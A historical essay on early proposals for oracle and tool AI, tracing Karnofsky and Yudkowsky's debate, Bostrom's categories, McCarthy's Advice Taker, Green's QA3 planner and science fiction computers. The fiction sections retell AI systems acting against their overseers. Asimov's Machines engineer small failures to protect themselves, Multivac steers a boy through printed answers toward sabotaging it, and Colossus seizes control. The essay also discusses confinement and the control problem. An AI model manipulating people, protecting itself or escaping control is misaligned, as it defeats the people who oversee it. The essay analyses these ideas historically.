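# Early Proposals to Build AI as an Oracle or a Tool, and How They Were Received

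## What counts as an oracle or a tool

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that only answers questions. A tool AI is a similar proposal for a program that works out information or plans and leaves a person to decide whether to use them. Some researchers have recommended both as safer than a machine that acts on its own, but they disagree about who thought of the idea first. In 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at an AI safety charity called the Singularity Institute, wrote that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good, Peter Norvig, Vernor Vinge or Isaac Asimov.

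McCarthy and Minsky helped found AI research in the 1950s. Good was a British statistician who wrote in the 1960s about machines more intelligent than any person. Norvig co-wrote the field's leading textbook, and Vinge and Asimov were science fiction writers with scientific training. Yudkowsky was answering Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had complained that the Institute ignored tools. He had some evidence for Norvig, whose textbook had three and a half pages on the risks of AI that did not mention tool AI as an obvious remedy. He named the other five without citing any texts. Anyone can check Yudkowsky's claim against what these people published, but the terms need fixed definitions because the early texts are older than the phrases "tool AI" and "oracle AI".

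### Agent and tool

The simplest example, route planning, comes from Karnofsky. A route planner on a phone compares possible routes to the airport, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one on a map. A self-driving car can make the same comparison and then drive the route it selected. The planner is a tool, while the car is an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal.

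Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), described the difference between an agent and a tool with two short lists of instructions. Both start by calculating, from a set of data, which action A would give the highest value of some quantity P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports the calculation in a form that a person can follow, including A, the likely outcomes along the way, and other actions that also score well on P.

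Karnofsky had sketched the same idea a year earlier as a few lines of code, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program first builds a scoring rule U from what the user asks for. For each possible action *a*, it then predicts an outcome f(*a*, D), computes the score U(f(*a*, D)), and keeps the action with the highest score so far. The last line reports the highest-scoring action. Changing "report" to "execute" in that line would turn the tool into an agent.

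Suppose the motorway takes 35 minutes, the ring road 40 and the coast road 50, and U favours short journeys. The phone and the self-driving car both select the motorway. The driver with the phone can still take the coast road for the view, or add a condition and ask again, whereas the car has already taken its passenger onto the motorway.

So an agent differs from a tool in what happens to the program's result, not in its intelligence or in whether it contains a maximising calculation. What happens to the result depends partly on what people connect the program to. Karnofsky remarked that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up to it. Tallinn asked whether a programmer could turn the planner into an agent simply by adding a main loop around it, and Karnofsky answered that this was probably right, but not definitely. The same program can also run as either an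 agent or a tool. IBM's Watson gave spoken answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

Collecting data is hard to classify because a planner that requests the latest traffic data from a server has, strictly speaking, acted in the world. Karnofsky's rule was to treat the data as fixed, allow at most a small set of approved ways of getting more, and otherwise have the program recommend further data collection to its user. This rule works well enough for map software, but it is harder to apply to an imagined machine that can run its own experiments before answering.

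### Oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an Oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) gives almost the same definition and applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Such a machine could tell a driver how to reach the airport by noon, or a chemist which compound to test, but it would only print the answer.

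In a history of AI proposals, "oracle" is informative only if it means a very capable system whose sole output is answers. Without the requirement of great ability, the term would also cover many ordinary devices. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats calculators as narrow oracles that already surpass people. By that standard, a phone's route planner is a narrow oracle too.

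The definition covers machines that work differently inside. Bostrom allows an oracle to be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. For example, two route planners could have identical screens. One sorts routes and displays the result. The other has the goal of making accurate forecasts and selects whatever display best serves that goal. If it forecasts a traffic jam on the ring road, it can make the forecast come true by sending more drivers there. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a general form of this problem, in which a system can make questions easier to answer by changing the world they are about. Some writers therefore define an oracle as a machine that aims to answer questions, while others leave open whether it has a goal.

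Karnofsky changed his usage. In 2011 he described his planner as a form of oracle, but by 2012 he insisted that a tool was importantly different. The oracles he had read about were either hostile machines trapped in a box or machines with a carefully designed goal that left them "wishing" to be helpful, whereas his tool had no driving goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy then joined the two words again and wrote of a "tool-Oracle AI". Usage shifted this much within about four years, among people who were reading one another, so we should not expect a story or a lecture from the 1950s to fit any one of these usages exactly. Where an early author says only that a machine answers questions, we can call it an oracle, but we can't tell whether it has goals.

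Bostrom also names two kinds of machine that do more than answer questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, like a car that takes its passenger to the airport and parks. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, like a fleet of cars that decides for itself who should travel and when. Either may describe its plan before it starts. A car that displays the route and then drives it is still an agent, so displaying or explaining a plan does not by itself make a machine an oracle or a tool.

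### Confinement and the control problem

Confinement, which many writers call boxing, means limiting a machine's contact with the outside world. If the software from the self-driving car runs on a computer in a locked room, with no car attached and no network, it is still a program for choosing and carrying out journeys, but its surroundings prevent it from carrying them out. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise treat confinement as an external constraint on a machine and Oracle AI as an internal one, built into its design. They also report a consensus that external constraints might provide some extra time with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones.

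In practice, a confined agent and an oracle can look alike. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, pointed out that people could not even observe a perfectly sealed machine, let alone benefit from it. A useful box therefore needs some channel to the outside, and if that channel carries only answers, the person at the keyboard sees no difference between the two. A story about a computer in a vault that answers typed questions could describe either, or both at once. To tell which, the reader has to look for what the author says about the machine's design and the reason for the vault.

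Both ideas belong to what writers now call the control problem, the question of how people can keep a machine more intelligent than themselves from acting against their interests. The problem begins when the people who receive a plan can no longer judge it for themselves. An ordinary route planner does not raise it, because a driver can see when a route leads into a lake. Good had this problem in mind when he made the benefits of a superhuman machine depend on its being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden et al. (2023) quote these words in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

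Bostrom presents oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools as different approaches, but thinks that each could more or less do the work of the others. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the difficulty is that information has effects of its own. A route planner that recommends different roads to different drivers can shift traffic across a whole city without controlling any of the cars.

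### Usefulness and safety as separate reasons

There are two different reasons to build a machine that only informs. The first is that it is useful or easy to build. Displaying a route takes much less engineering than driving it, and people will pay for the display. The second is safety, because a person can reject the machine's plan before it is carried out.

Karnofsky argued that tools should be the default picture of future AI, because practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does. He also argued that a general AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other, but Yudkowsky disputed both.

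The reason for limiting a machine to advice matters most once acting becomes more useful than advising. A company that displays routes only because its cars cannot steer will lose interest in the display once they can, but a designer who wanted the driver as a check still has a reason to keep the driver, even if this makes the car less convenient. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe areas where practical pressures already favour letting machines act. High-frequency trading programs make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one, and in some missile-defence systems the operator has only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that Oracle AIs are unlikely to remain pure oracles for long. Their evidence comes from narrow systems in competitive fields, so it is a better guide to commercial and military pressure than to what a cautious laboratory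 would do. It does show that an advisory role adopted only for convenience offers little lasting protection.

The human check can also weaken while it formally remains in place. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a concern about APACHE, an expert system (a program that advises users by applying coded specialist rules to a case) for doctors. As doctors came to trust it, they might follow its medical recommendations automatically and find it hard to challenge them. The program would then in effect be making clinical decisions, though it would still be a tool by definition.

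Many early researchers gave only practical reasons for writing question-answering programs, which derive answers from stored facts, usually by logical deduction. They wanted the answers or wanted to learn how a machine could reason. Someone who describes such a program without mentioning danger has not proposed a safeguard, even if the same design would serve as one. The author's view of safety remains unknown, and later readers should not assume either concern or indifference.

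### Later labels and Turing's older oracle

The labels are recent. The reference page *Tool AI* credits Karnofsky with coining the term. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea, under the names "tool mode" and "tool AGI", to his 2011 discussion with Tallinn, and adds that somebody had probably proposed it before. "Oracle AI" is a little older, since Karnofsky was already using it in 2011 as other people's term. Pablo's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Bostrom was "apparently" the first to suggest it. These credits are reasonable evidence of where the terms came from, but weak evidence of who first imagined a machine that would answer and not act.

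According to Burden et al., writing on AI risk shifted from speculation towards decision theory in the 2000s, when writers began to treat advanced AI as a rational agent that acts to maximise expected value. Before then, authors had less reason to say whether a machine was an agent or a tool, and many did not.

A famous and much older use of "oracle" has a different meaning. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a computing machine that could, at certain steps, consult an oracle and receive the correct answer to a problem that no ordinary computing procedure can solve. He used the device to compare degrees of unsolvability. Turing stated that the oracle itself could not be a machine, and it supplies answers to a computation rather than to a person seeking advice. His paper is about the limits of computation and has no bearing on whether an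 intelligent machine would be safer if it only answered questions.

### Four questions for every case

With the terms fixed, the same questions can be put to a novel, a lecture or a computer program:

1. **Was the output only information?** A machine that prints the route to the airport qualifies. A machine that prints the route and also starts the car does not. The answer has to take in every connection that the author gave the machine.
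2. **Did the author mean that limit as a safeguard?** A "yes" needs some passage that names a danger and presents the limit as protection against it.
3. **Did the author assume a machine that surpasses people?** Drivers can catch a route planner's mistakes by looking at the road. They have no such check on a machine that understands the whole subject better than they do.
4. **Who replied, and how?** A critic might say that advice can do harm, that people would hand over control anyway, or that the machine would get out. Each reply shows what contemporaries took the proposal to be.

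These questions also show what it would take to prove Yudkowsky wrong. He claimed that the six men he named had not seen planning machines smarter than people as the obvious answer to the danger that such machines pose. A text in which one of the six recommended, for the sake of safety, limiting a superhuman machine to giving information would count against him, especially if the author treated this as the natural first answer rather than one option among several. A program of ordinary ability that gives advice would not contradict him, nor would a superhuman adviser whose author thought it dangerous.

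## Answering machines in science fiction, from Asimov to Adams

Isaac Asimov, one of the six men on Yudkowsky's list, wrote several stories in the 1950s about computers that advise a whole society. Robert Sheckley, D. F. Jones and Douglas Adams added others between 1953 and 1979. Something goes wrong in almost all of these stories, but most are not clear warnings against machines that only answer questions, because the trouble comes from the machine's goals or from the people who obey it. Jones's computer could also act from the start.

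### The Machines of *The Evitable Conflict*

Asimov's robots obey three rules built into their brains, the Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

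*The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the last story in the collection *I, Robot*, extends the First Law to four vast calculating machines. In 2052, each Machine plans the economy of one region of the Earth. Officials supply data, and the Machine returns answers about matters such as steel output or the labour available for a canal. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, remarks that a Machine cannot enforce obedience. People follow its recommendations because they have found that they do worse otherwise.

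Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes twenty thousand tons too much, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden miss their targets, and a food plant at Tientsin lays off workers. Byerley cannot get anyone to check the Machines, because no one can follow their design. Mathematicians designed a first brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated the step about ten times. When Byerley asks a Machine to account for the steel figures, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation". He comes to suspect that the Society for Humanity, whose members include industrialists who resent taking instructions from a computer, is ignoring the Machines' answers to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

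Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that ignoring the answers would achieve nothing, because whenever an executive departs from one, his departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. If a steel director always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine recommends, and the best output is 110,000 tons, the Machine recommends 100,000. The director then produces the right amount while thinking he has defied it.

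Calvin believes the Machines caused the recent losses deliberately. Members of the Society were involved in the steel surplus, the canal delay and the trouble at Almaden, and in each case they have lost their positions or soon will. The canal's engineer complained that the Machine had changed its answer after he followed it. In her view, the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic disorder would harm humanity most, and destroying the Machines would be the most likely way to cause it, so the Machines protect themselves by arranging small failures for their opponents, hurting nobody more than necessary.

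Restricting the Machines to giving answers does not cause any of this, but it does not prevent it either. The First Law gives the Machines a goal, and they have power because people act on answers that they can't check. A planner that aimed only at good steel forecasts might also allow for the director's disobedience, if its designers had told it to predict what people would do with its output, but it would have no reason to make him lose his job.

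Asimov leaves open whether the outcome is bad. Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, while she thinks it may be wonderful because it would end war. Readers of *I, Robot* already know that Calvin thinks Byerley was a robot, in which case even the system's nominal head would not be human.

Retellings tend to leave out that the Machines can only answer questions and give advice. For example, Deseret News (2026) described them as "in charge of the global robot economy" and managing every detail. However, Calvin herself says elsewhere in the book that they are running the world.

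### Whether Asimov had the idea of a tool

Asimov's character Hiram Mackenzie, who governs the Northern Region, tells Byerley that the Machine "is only a tool after all". He means that it does people's calculations for them, but they still have to discover new data and think of the right questions. In his example, an experienced cotton buyer pulls a tuft from a bale, feels it, listens to it crackle, perhaps touches it with his tongue, and names its grade. The buyer can't explain what he is testing for, so nobody can turn his knowledge into data for the Machine.

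Mackenzie knows more about robotics than the other regional governors do, and nothing in the story contradicts him about cotton. But if Calvin is right, he is badly wrong about the Machine. By 1950, then, Asimov had described a planning machine that humans could not check and that produced only answers. He had a character call it a tool, in a plot where that reassuring description proves wrong.

Asimov did not present the limit on the Machines as a safeguard. Calvin says that they have narrow functions because they are so specialised, and the people who trust them cite the First Law or the quality of the answers. In *Evidence*, the preceding story in *I, Robot*, she says that a robot would make the best possible civil executive because the Laws would make it incapable of harming people or ruling as a tyrant. Calvin need not speak for Asimov, but she does not object to machines holding office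 if they have the right rules built in. Vinge disputed built-in rules of this kind in 1993. Asimov also did not reserve the word "robot" for machines that move about and do things. His collection *The Complete Robot* has a group of stories headed "Some Immobile Robots".

These stories therefore support Yudkowsky's claim as he worded it. Asimov's characters rely on the Laws to deal with the danger, and a machine that only plans and advises was not his obvious solution. But it would be wrong to say that the idea never occurred to him.

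### Multivac

Asimov returned to the subject in a loosely connected series about a giant computer called Multivac, whose powers change from story to story. In *Franchise* (1955) it replaces the American electorate. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) explains that in November 2008 Multivac absorbs most of the available information about economic and political conditions and estimates who will win. It cannot measure a few social influences, so it selects one representative citizen and questions him about the mood of the country. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the only question this man, Norman Muller, remembers afterwards is what he thought of the price of eggs, which he did not know.

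In the 1950s, computers began to predict elections from small numbers of votes. Asimov's "Franchise" reduces that number to a single voter. The computer in the story works correctly. If citizens have lost something, it is because their society accepts a forecast in place of a vote. The computer could have made the same forecast just before an ordinary election without depriving anyone of anything.

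In Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), set initially in 2061, two drunken attendants make a five-dollar bet and ask the computer Multivac whether anyone can reverse the increase of entropy, the process by which usable energy runs down until every star is dead. Multivac prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. People ask its successors the same question over trillions of years and get the same reply. By the time the last computer works out the answer, no one is left to hear it, so it answers "by demonstration" and creates light.

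These computers act as well as answer questions. The second one, the Microvac, steers a family's spaceship, and later models design and build their own successors. Their only failure is that the answer comes too late for the people who wanted it, because the problem is hard. They also report accurately when they lack the data to answer. The one false report comes from a father, who reads the Microvac's printed "insufficient data", tells his frightened daughters that the computer will take care of everything, and destroys the strip.

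Multivac, the computer in Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), comes much closer to doing harm purely by answering. It now holds a file on every adult. Each morning it lists the crimes that people are likely to commit that day, with probabilities, and officers step in beforehand. Anyone may also type a personal question in a public booth and receive a printed card.

One forecast worries two officials so much that they hide it from their chairman. It gives a 12.3 per cent probability that someone will try to destroy Multivac, and it points to Joseph Manners of Baltimore. Ali Othman, the senior official, places Manners under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 per cent. It rises to 22.4 per cent after he has Manners taken into custody. Othman remembers only then that Multivac files children under their fathers' names, and that the forecast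 is about Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben. Ben has meanwhile gone to a booth to ask how he can help his father. The card he gets there has instructions to go to Washington, what to say to the guards, and which small lever to push down when a red light appears. He doesn't know that this would wreck enough circuits to need a month of repairs, and two men grab him just before he can do it.

Othman concludes that Multivac planned all of it, accusing the father so that the son would come and ask for help, and choosing this family because Ben looked exactly like a page who worked in the building. Othman then types a question nobody has asked before, asking Multivac what it wants more than anything else, and it replies on a card, "I want to die."

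In this plot Multivac uses only forecasts and answers. The story is a fair counterexample to the claim that a machine that only outputs information can't carry out a plan, because the plan can run through people who do as the card says. But Multivac attempts the plan because it wants to die, and the answers are only the means. A Multivac with hands could have pulled the lever itself without warning anyone. Instead, its instructions required it to report that it was in growing danger and to keep a record of the card it gave Ben, which the officers used to find him. Because Multivac had to work through answers, Othman had a chance to stop it. He doesn't expect to have that chance again, since he thinks Multivac will learn to hide facts and leave things out of its records.

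In Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), a woman named Noreen objects to people's dependence on Multivac. She says that they could run the robots, farms, mines and factories themselves, and that further help from it "will soften us to death". In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the Society for Humanity similarly accuses the Machines of destroying human initiative. Any machine that does people's work well enough makes them dependent on it, whether it acts for them or advises them.

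### Sheckley's Answerer and Adams's Deep Thought

In one early story, the problem does come from limiting the machine to answering questions. Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953) describes a machine called Answerer, which a vanished race left alone on a planet to serve less advanced peoples. Answerer knows everything, is eager to help, has no hidden purpose and threatens nobody.

Answerer's visitors learn almost nothing from it. A being named Lek, whose kind has spent all of time collecting a substance called purple, asks why they collect it, and Answerer tells him that his question has no meaning. Two human scientists, Lingman and Morran, ask what life is. Answerer replies that they are using the word for part of a larger phenomenon and that the part makes no sense without the whole. Lingman realizes that all their questions are like asking him why he was born under Scorpio, which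 he could not answer in terms of the zodiac because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. Morran asks Answerer to reply in its own terms, but it can only answer valid questions. Lingman, already old and ill, apparently dies beside the machine without an answer.

In Sheckley's story, Answerer itself says that its design is at fault because its builders didn't allow it to try to untangle a confused question. The usual definition of an oracle is less restrictive. An oracle could tell Lingman which of his assumptions was wrong, or suggest a better question, and still only be supplying information. The story therefore counts against a machine that can't go beyond the literal question, but not against an oracle that can.

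A more talkative oracle has its own risk, because a machine that decides what its users ought to have asked has some influence over what they want. In *The Evitable Conflict*, Calvin says that the Machines guide humanity's future "not only simply in direct answer to our direct questions" but according to their view of the whole situation. Sheckley and Asimov described the two extremes, and there is plenty of room between them. An oracle could, for example, ask users to explain what they are looking for, as a librarian does, without taking charge of their lives.

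Standard Ebooks' *Short Fiction* points out that Sheckley's story came twenty-six years before Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979). Adams's computer, Deep Thought, is asked for the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. Its answer, forty-two, is useless because nobody knows exactly what the question is. Unlike Sheckley's Answerer, which refuses a badly put question, Deep Thought answers one. In real life a refusal would usually be safer, because the user would learn that something was wrong with the question. "Forty-two" is harmless only because it is obviously useless. If a vague question produced a sensible-looking economic plan, the plan could do a lot of damage because the users had failed to say what they meant. A machine that acted on the same vague instructions would be worse, since nobody could look at the plan first.

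### Colossus, Cade and the question of likelihood

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, summarises the plot of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966): the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of these improves itself enough to seize control of the planet. Colossus is a defence computer that commands nuclear missiles, so it is not an adviser. Its takeover shows the danger of giving a machine weapons, but has no bearing on whether a machine without them would be safe.

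The timeline adds that Jones's scenario may be "particularly likely". That might be true, but a novel can't be evidence for it. A coherent plot can show that a failure is conceivable, so *All the Troubles of the World* is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a machine can't possibly do harm by answering questions. But a plot can't show how often such a failure would happen, because writers choose events that make a story. Counting stories doesn't help, since these writers all needed something to go wrong. Writers also decide what the machine is like. Asimov made Multivac want to die, and Othman explains that it has grown complicated enough to react like a living thing and that fifty years of taking on humanity's troubles have tired it out.

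To judge how likely the plot is, we need reasons from outside it, and C. M. Cade offered some in a work of non-fiction published the same year as *Colossus*. Cade, whom *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, argued that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, and that a nation that had built one would want to use it to the full, which meant using it for major decisions of national policy. Its leaders would then face an "awful dilemma", because restricting the machine's data would limit its ability to make effective decisions, while giving it everything would in effect surrender control of the nation to its judgement.

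Cade doubted that caution would stop countries from making this choice. He argued that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, so sooner or later somebody would build one. Other nations would have to hand over control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or fall under the power of those that already had. He expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth, and the quoted passage suggests no way to avoid it.

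Cade's argument is a better guide to likelihood than a novel because it gives causes that a reader can examine. Some of them are weak. Having full data does not in itself give anyone authority. A finance ministry can know far more about the economy than a parliament, but the parliament still votes on the budget. The second half of the dilemma works only if leaders cannot overrule the machine or would lose too much by doing so. Cade argues that competition would deter them, since a country that second-guessed excellent advice would fall behind one that followed it. Sotala and Yampolskiy made a similar point about trading programs and missile defence half a century later. But in the quoted passage, Cade gives no evidence for his assumptions that the machine's advice would be good enough to decide the contest between nations and that it would do so quickly.

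Asimov treated the restriction of data as all or nothing. A government could supply trade figures and weather records while withholding military codes and the files on its own officials, and so get worse advice on some subjects but keep more control over others. Multivac needed personal files to discover that a boy in Baltimore looked like a page in Washington. Withholding those files would have prevented it from choosing the Manners family, but also from forecasting any crimes.

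## McCarthy's Advice Taker and the advice-giving programs that followed

While Asimov was writing his Multivac stories, John McCarthy, the first name on Yudkowsky's list, was planning a real program that would reason about everyday life. He described it in 1958 at a conference in Teddington, England, and called it the Advice Taker. The advice came from users, who would improve the program by telling it things instead of rewriting its code. Whether the program would also advise people and leave them to act depended on what it did with its conclusions.

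### Facts, deductions and commands

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed writing everything the Advice Taker knew as sentences in a logical language. Some sentences would state facts, such as where the desk is, and others would state what somebody wants. A deduction routine would repeatedly take some of these sentences as premises and draw the conclusions that followed directly from them. A user would correct the program by adding a sentence, without having to know how the rest of it worked.

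The conclusions could be statements or commands. The program added deduced statements to the facts it reasoned from and carried out deduced commands. As proposed, then, the Advice Taker was an agent. It would start from a goal, work out what to do, and do it, which corresponds to a last line of "execute" in Karnofsky's sketch.

The actions McCarthy listed were modest, though. The program could print sentences, move them between lists, and start a new round of deduction. People would follow its work on displays and could intervene by hand. Computers in 1958 could do little else, and McCarthy did not present the short list as a precaution. He wrote that the actions "may include" these, so a later builder could have added a motor without departing from the design.

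### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with these sentences:

```
at(I, desk)          at(home, county)       walkable(home)
at(desk, home)       at(airport, county)    drivable(county)
at(car, home)        want(at(I, airport))
```

It also has some general rules. One makes "at" carry over from smaller places to larger ones, so a desk at home is also in the county. Another allows walking between any two places in a walkable area. A similar rule allows driving within a drivable area if the traveller is at the car. Another rule is that someone who has gone to a place is then at that place.

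The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so the program deduces can(go(desk, car, walking)). If the man does this, at(I, car) becomes true. Home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so once he is at the car he can do go(home, airport, driving), which makes at(I, airport) true. A chaining rule then joins the two steps into a plan to walk to the car and drive to the airport.

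Up to this point the program has deduced only statements about what is possible. The command comes from one last rule, which says roughly that if a two-step plan leads from the present situation to something wanted, do the first step. The program therefore concludes:

```
do(go(desk, car, walking))
```

The order to drive would need another deduction, starting from the new fact that the man is at the car.

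It isn't clear who is supposed to walk to the car. The sentences are written in the first person, as if the program were sitting at the desk, yet no computer of the time could walk. If the program printed the command for a person to read, it would be giving directions, much like a route planner, and the person could ignore them. If the program were inside a robot, the same command would make the robot walk. McCarthy was interested in how a machine could reach the conclusion at all, and he did not say which of these he had in mind.

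### Bar-Hillel's objections

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened the debate at the conference by saying that McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. He then disputed several steps in the airport example.

McCarthy's program used the rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Bar-Hillel took "at" to mean something like "right next to", which would make the rule false, because a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy met this objection fairly easily by explaining that he meant the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, for which the rule holds.

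Bar-Hillel also denied that the command followed from the premises. He objected that it might be cheaper to take a taxi, that the man might cancel his flight, and that the example never mentioned the time of departure or the speed of the car. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complicated model, but said he had proposed the example to study the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared at this level and that anyone who solved them could easily add the complications.

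This reply is less convincing, because the taxi is more than a missing detail. Under the last rule in the example, the program starts on any plan that leads to something wanted. If the car and a stolen motorcycle would both get the man to the airport, the program has no reason to prefer the car. Someone has to tell it about costs, side effects and competing wants, and it is hard to know when that list is complete.

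Bar-Hillel's most important objection was about how a machine with millions of facts in memory would find the dozen relevant to getting to the airport, a question McCarthy had left for another paper. Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant and irrelevant to a given problem, and he pointed out that many people find this hard too. McCarthy's reply concerned a different aspect of memory. He wanted the machine to deduce that one can drive from home to the airport, because storing such a sentence for every pair of places would be cheating. A county with a thousand known places has almost half a million pairs. That is a good reason to use general rules, but it doesn't explain how the machine would choose among them.

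Oliver Selfridge, an American researcher on machine perception, thought Bar-Hillel was applying the wrong test. He thought the question was whether McCarthy could make the program work, which nobody knew yet. When Bar-Hillel insisted that his criticisms were purely technical, Selfridge answered that a technical objection does not make an idea half-baked.

Two of Bar-Hillel's complaints about invalid reasoning could be mistaken for early safety warnings if taken out of context. He said that it would probably be bad advice to let a machine reason consistently from false premises, and that it would not "be wise to develop a programming language so powerful" that a machine would reach McCarthy's conclusion. The second remark is a joke about a language that can prove things that do not follow. Nobody in the printed discussion suggested that the Advice Taker might do harm, or that it would be safer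 if it only printed its commands.

### Questions whose answers are plans

In the 1960s, other researchers developed McCarthy's approach mainly through question-answering programs. Cordell Green and Bertram Raphael worked on these at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory in California. In *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems*, they wrote that such a program must be able to do at least three things: accept and store facts, find the stored items relevant to a query, and present the answer or deduce a reasonable one when memory held only part of it. Finding relevant items, which Bar-Hillel had raised as a problem, was now a stated requirement.

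A program of this kind takes typed facts and a question and prints an answer, so it looks like a pure oracle on a small scale. But Green found that the answer could also be a plan of action.

Green's program QA3 used first-order logic, a standard language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. It proved statements by resolution, a mechanical method that assumes the opposite of the desired conclusion and looks for a contradiction. When an ordinary prover finds the contradiction, it can report only that the conclusion is true. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, extended the method so that QA3 could also produce an object that met the condition in the question. If asked whether anyone in the building speaks Danish, such a program can give a name instead of just "yes".

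Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, applied the same extension to situations. Consider a robot at place *a* and a box at place *b*, with the starting situation called *s0*. The expression walk(*x*, *y*, *s*) names the situation that results if the robot walks from *x* to *y* in situation *s*, and push(*x*, *y*, *s*) does the same for pushing the box. A simplified version of the logic, with rules that hold for all places and situations, looks like this:

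```
Start:         At(robot, a, s0)
               At(box, b, s0)

Walking:       At(robot, x, s)  →  At(robot, y, walk(x, y, s))

Pushing:       At(robot, x, s) ∧ At(box, x, s)
                                →  At(box, y, push(x, y, s))

No change:     At(box, z, s)    →  At(box, z, walk(x, y, s))

Question:      ∃s At(box, c, s)
```

The question is whether there is a situation *s* in which the box is at *c*. The prover assumes that there isn't and looks for a contradiction. By the pushing rule, the box can reach *c* from any situation in which the robot and the box are in the same place. They start apart, but the walking rule gives At(robot, b, walk(a, b, s0)), and the no-change rule gives At(box, b, walk(a, b, s0)), since walking doesn't move the box. The robot and the box are now both at *b*, so the pushing rule gives At(box, c, push(b, c, walk(a, b, s0))), which contradicts the assumption.

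The prover has kept track of the situation that it used, so it can return more than "yes":

```
s = push(b, c, walk(a, b, s0))
```

Read from the inside out, this is a set of instructions to start in *s0*, walk from *a* to *b*, and then push the box from *b* to *c*. The question was only whether a certain situation could exist, but the name of the situation also records how to bring it about.

Green reported that QA3 solved two well-known puzzles, Monkey and Bananas, in which a monkey has to move a box to reach some fruit, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. QA3 also wrote simple computer programs and solved practical problems for a simple robot.

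Anyone who can ask whether a situation is possible can get directions for producing it, so limiting a machine to answers does not limit it to harmless facts. The answer is also guaranteed to meet only the conditions stated in the question. If pushing the box knocks over a lamp, the plan above is still a correct answer, because the question didn't mention the lamp. To protect the lamp, the user would have to ask for a situation in which the box is at *c* and the lamp is unbroken, and give the program some rules about lamps. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show the likely outcomes and some alternatives along with its best plan, whereas a proof in this style returns only one plan that works.

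### The same plan in a robot

SRI put these plans into practice. In *Research in Advanced Formal Theorem-Proving Techniques*, Green, Yates and colleagues (1969) described a continuing project to apply artificial intelligence to the control of a "mobile automaton", and said that its problem-solving research had so far relied largely on theorem proving. The automaton was Shakey, a wheeled robot that had a television camera, moved between rooms and pushed large blocks. A person typed in a goal, the theorem prover searched for a situation in which the goal held, and other programs turned the resulting list of actions into movements.

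In this way, a question-answering program became the planning part of an agent. The SRI team connected its output to a wheeled robot without having to change the logic or the form of the answer. Karnofsky's remark about hooking Google Maps up to a car and Tallinn's question about adding a main loop describe what SRI engineers had done more than forty years earlier, because they wanted a robot that could carry out a task.

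The method worked badly on anything but small problems, which worried the SRI researchers. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, wrote that the prover had to re-establish every unchanged and irrelevant property of the world after each action, and that its efficiency depended heavily on how the programmer put the problem into logic. In the example above, a single no-change rule keeps the box in place during a walk. If the room holds thirty objects and the plan has five steps, the prover may need up to 150 deductions to confirm that the objects have not moved. McCarthy and the British researcher Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

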